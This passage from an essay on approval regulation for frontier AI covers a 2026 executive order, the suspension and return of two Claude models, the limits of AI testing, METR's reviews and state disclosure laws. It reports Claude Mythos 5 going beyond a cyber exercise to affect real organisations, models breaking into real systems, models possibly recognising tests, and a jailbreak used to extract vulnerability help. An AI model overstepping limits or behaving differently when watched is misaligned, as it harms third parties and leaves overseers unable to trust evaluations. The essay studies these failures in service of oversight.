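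Foreign data centres are even harder to monitor, especially if a foreign government sponsors the work. Drug regulators have a milder version of this problem because a bad medicine sold abroad mostly harms patients there, whereas someone can use a model trained abroad to attack an American hospital from anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore expect international agreement on rules to matter far more for AI than for drugs.

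### The 2026 executive order

The United States began reviewing frontier models in 2026 without passing a licensing law. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review would therefore come before limited release, which may be well before the public launch. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

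The FDA can stop a human trial during its own 30-day review, but the order gives officials no such power. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if the criteria are too narrow, major developers decline to take part, or the review is too short to find the risks.

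### Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

A week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

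According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail. Anthropic added that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government had withdrawn a model over something that people could already do with competing models.

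Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says this blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department tested the old and new safeguards. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. A licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to the official letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

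In practice, officials judged the combination of model, safeguards and users, not the model alone. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but officials first cleared Mythos for particular customers while Fable stayed offline. Fable came back after Anthropic changed the software around it.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, after telling officials who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company says it limited the release at the government's request and does not want this process to become "the long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a limit of about 20 partners.

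### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August. They planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). They also planned to exempt lower-cost open models, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption would spare small developers a burden, but it would also cover models that nobody can recall after release. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had also largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

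In September the government released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, which had sued for them. Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an FDA-like regime three years earlier, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records revealed the government's AI evaluation framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

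### Voluntary review or disguised licensing?

The White House presents the order as work done "hand-in-hand with American industry", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale agreed that the scheme was voluntary, telling clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the order "does not condition public release on government approval".

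The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the present arrangement worse in some ways. The FDA at least follows an established process and has to decide on technical grounds. Nobody outside the government knows what made Fable too dangerous or safe enough to return, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

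The order's disclaimer does not settle this dispute, because it states only that nothing in that section of the order authorises licensing. It leaves intact the export powers that the government used against Fable. Cato is right that officials had a veto. There is less support for its claim that the episode shows companies will face retaliation if they refuse the tests, since Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the launch and still lost access to its model.

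The review in the order does not meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, because a developer can decline it or release the model regardless of what officials find. Fable's first release doesn't meet it either, because the government stepped in three days after the release. Fable's return fits much better, because Anthropic had to satisfy officials, who tested the new safeguards before lifting the controls. GPT-5.6 is a borderline case, because officials previewed the model and its release was then narrowed at their request.

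Even for Fable's return, Anthropic had no standard it could read beforehand. A veto without a known standard gives developers little guidance about what to test. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set by statute.

The export controls were also an unreliable veto. They barred foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A developer that checked nationality could have kept serving customers in the United States.

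## Defining harms, testing for them and informing the regulator

Officials let Claude Fable return without publishing how safe it had to be. A drug reviewer can set a clearer standard for an injury like liver damage. Doctors can detect the damage with blood tests, a scan or an examination of the organ, so they can count the cases in a trial. Researchers also know how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of similar indicators for catastrophic AI risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation.

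### Harms without probabilities

Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. An AI system taking over a power grid is an example, because engineers can describe the event but have no past cases from which to estimate how likely it is. Under radical uncertainty, people cannot list all the possible events. For example, a capable model might cause harm in a way that nobody has thought of.

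Carpenter and Ezell also raise what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one. A regulator who has only seen AI systems write malware may prepare only for more malware.

Carpenter makes the difficulty more precise in his January 2024 draft by borrowing a simple model from insurance. Total harm up to time *t* is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

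where N(t) is the number of harmful events by then and each Y is the cost of one event. To forecast the total, a regulator needs to know both how often the events happen and how much they cost.

Suppose a drug damages the livers of 2 in every 10,000 patients, at an average cost of $200,000 per case. If a million people take it, the regulator can expect 200 cases and $40 million of harm. Now suppose no AI system has taken over a power grid in five years. That record hardly narrows the range of expected harm. The arithmetic used for Tutt's self-driving cars lets the regulator be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.6 takeovers a year. Expected harm could then be as high as $600 million a year if a takeover would cost $1 billion, or $60 billion a year if it would cost $100 billion.

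Carpenter's simplest version also assumes that costs follow an exponential distribution, in which only about one event in 22,000 is more than ten times as costly as the average. This assumption would rule out most catastrophes. The model also treats events as independent, although thousands of companies may use the same AI system and suffer the same fault on the same day. Carpenter offers the formula only to show how much a regulator would have to know, and he warns that the worst harms may grow over time.

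### Describing harms before they happen

Carpenter's remedy is "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems describe in detail what could go wrong and what damage it would do. He suggests using war games and even fiction, and offers four scenarios to start with, in which AI systems take over transport, take over power grids, create and release biological weapons, or seize existing weapons. For each, he asks when it would happen and how the damage would be distributed.

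Pharmacology offers a partial precedent, since researchers described poisoning in animals and then in patients before anyone could analyze it statistically. But they were describing injuries they could see, whereas a war game produces only a hypothetical account. Carpenter's scenarios also overlap, because an AI system that seized weapons might also disable the power grid. A regulator who added up the scenarios' probabilities would count some events twice.

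Carpenter warns against regulating by the worst case anyone can imagine. In the earlier example, release was worth 10 to society and a harmful product cost 100, so the regulator could approve if the probability of harm was below 0.10. If somebody imagines a loss of 10 million instead, the probability has to be below one in a million, which would take six independent passes on the earlier test. With an infinite loss, no number of passes would be enough. Carpenter wants any worst-case exercise to include humanity's best response to the disaster, which should reduce the estimated loss.

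### What a pass is worth

The test in that example passed 90% of safe products and 10% of harmful ones, and 30% of products were harmful. If 60% of harmful products passed instead, and the other figures stayed the same, the chance of a pass would be (0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.60), or 0.81. Harmful products would account for 0.18 of that, so a product that passed would still have a 0.22 probability of being harmful. The regulator would have to refuse it, even though the firm would want to launch it.

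A regulator that doesn't know the test has become this weak will do worse, because it will think a pass has lowered the probability of harm to 0.045. It will approve the model expecting a gain of 5.5, when the true expectation is a loss of about 12. Four passes in a row would justify approval if the results were independent, but a model that passes because it can recognise a test will probably pass the repeats for the same reason.

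Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why AI tests may be weak in this way. One common method is red-teaming, structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully. Like financial stress tests, it favours scenarios that somebody has already imagined. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices. The test questions may also have been in a model's training data, or training may have led the model to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

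Evidence from 2026 supports much of this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. METR (2026) reported that it could not use these tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities and would need to develop more hard ones. It still judged that Mythos probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research are also saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer reveal much.

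Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had not set out to measure this behaviour, but the result shows that testers can count at least some kinds of AI misconduct, much as doctors count liver injuries. If the runs were independent, the rate in that setting was probably between 11% and 35%. But the setting was unusual, and the count doesn't measure how much damage such actions would do elsewhere.

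The institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that these models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at spotting tests. A regulator would want to approve them only in the first case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

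### What the regulator does not see

Approval also depends on the regulator getting the test results. Carpenter and Ezell outline several ways it might decide, or fail to decide, with incomplete information. It may never learn that a lab exists, or it may know about the lab but see only some of its tests. It may review a model thoroughly but miss a version that another company has modified. It may also see every test and still be misled because the tests failed to detect the danger.

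Even a well-known lab can have models that the public has never seen, such as the unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2 in its August report. A regulator that waited for a release application would know nothing about it. Outsiders can investigate earlier if companies give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

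Carpenter and Ezell mainly worry that developers will keep information to themselves, though they note that some of it may never be written down. A developer may also be unaware of relevant facts, as Anthropic was this year. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

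The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other cases as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The August risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is. A duty to disclose would not have revealed either problem sooner, but an inspector who asked for the records might have.

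### METR inside Anthropic

Every quarter, bank regulators see hundreds or even thousands of figures on each bank holding company, including what it spends on consultants and outside lawyers. Carpenter and Ezell add that government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. That figure is probably too high, because the labour statistics they cite also count financial examiners at private firms, but even a tenth of it would be far more inspectors than AI has.

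In September Dario Amodei compared independent evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors stationed in banks. METR's work at Anthropic is the best test of that comparison so far. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions.

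Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason is not very reassuring, because METR had been unable to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities in June. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

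METR had much better access for a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

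Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas under an approval law a regulator would have to settle that disagreement before the company could proceed.

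Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The points about staff and authority are hard to dispute. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have authority that banks cannot revoke. The social ties are also a reason for caution, but METR has published conclusions that embarrass Anthropic, which is some evidence that it is not merely a friendly reviewer.

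Redactions matter a great deal to outsiders but would matter less to a government regulator, which could read the full evidence and keep it confidential, as the FDA does with trade secrets. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can so that outside scientists can check their judgment and help develop standards. Pharmacologists and statisticians gave drug regulators that kind of help for decades.

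### Learning from lighter rules

To address these gaps, Carpenter and Ezell propose starting with lighter rules and learning from them. Drug regulation developed this way. Officials and scientists had worked out much of the method for judging whether drugs work before Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to the FDA's use of surrogate endpoints, such as tumour shrinkage, to judge drugs sooner. Carpenter suggests that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, might one day serve as a surrogate for more serious AI failures. He cites a program that often found a jailbreak in fewer than twenty attempts.

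Researchers can check a drug surrogate against what later happens to patients, but they have no set of AI catastrophes to compare with jailbreak rates. They could compare the rates with smaller harms, such as fraud or break-ins, but would still have to assume that the same weaknesses lead to catastrophes.

Learning also depends on the studies that companies owe after approval. Drug companies have been slow to complete them. By 2013, they had fulfilled only 31% of those owed for drugs approved in 2008. Carpenter cites later research that also found delays for drugs approved from 2013 to 2016, with more than seven in ten commitments and reports late by the end of 2020. If an AI regulator approved a model on thin evidence in return for a promise of further studies, it would need a way to make the company complete them.

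Europe's move towards stricter drug review is more encouraging, because it shows that lenient rules can be tightened. Regulators there once accepted applications that only summarised the trial data. But the change took decades, and AI companies release new models every few months.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three state laws now offer a chance to learn in this way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent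 audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), says no other state had required such audits.

Carpenter's draft lists questions that a registration or reporting law could help answer, and the state laws are well suited to answering them. One is how much useful evidence a minimal disclosure rule produces. Once the Illinois audits begin, officials could compare what auditors find with what the same companies have published in California. If the auditors keep finding serious problems that the published frameworks left out, disclosure alone is not enough.

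Carpenter also asks whether incident reports can reveal patterns. Many companies will have to report the same incident to New York by the third day and to California by the fifteenth, so officials could see how much a company learns in between. To calculate an incident rate, they would also need to know how often people used the model. Anthropic could compare its first three incidents with 141,000 transcripts, but a state office that received only three reports would not know the total. States could ask for usage figures and see whether they are worth collecting.

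Carpenter also asks how often companies develop models without telling the authorities. Whistleblowers may expose some cases, but others will stay hidden, so he suggests treating the known cases as a minimum.

We cannot learn from these laws how developers would behave if they needed permission to release a model. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered. A company would have a much stronger reason to test carefully and report fully if a regulator could block its model's release. Poor reports under the state laws would therefore not prove that approval would fail, and good reports might result more from the companies' goodwill than from the rules.

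### When there may be no second chance

Carpenter and Ezell themselves raise the most serious objection to gradual learning. A catastrophe could create conditions that are hard to escape, which may be a reason to begin with strict rules. Congress could strengthen drug law after each disaster because the country was still able to respond. Incident reports will mostly describe small harms, so they can warn of a catastrophe only if it results from similar faults.

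Carpenter also says in his draft that AI rules may be easier to reverse than drug rules, because professions, insurers and laboratories have not yet organised themselves around the AI rules. He uses this to argue for experimenting, but it also weakens the case for starting with light rules. If an approval law proved too strict, it would delay some products until the legislature repealed it, but the legislature could not undo a catastrophe. A strict law would still need a test that most harmful models fail. If 60% of harmful models passed, as in the example, a regulator relying on a single test would have to refuse every model.
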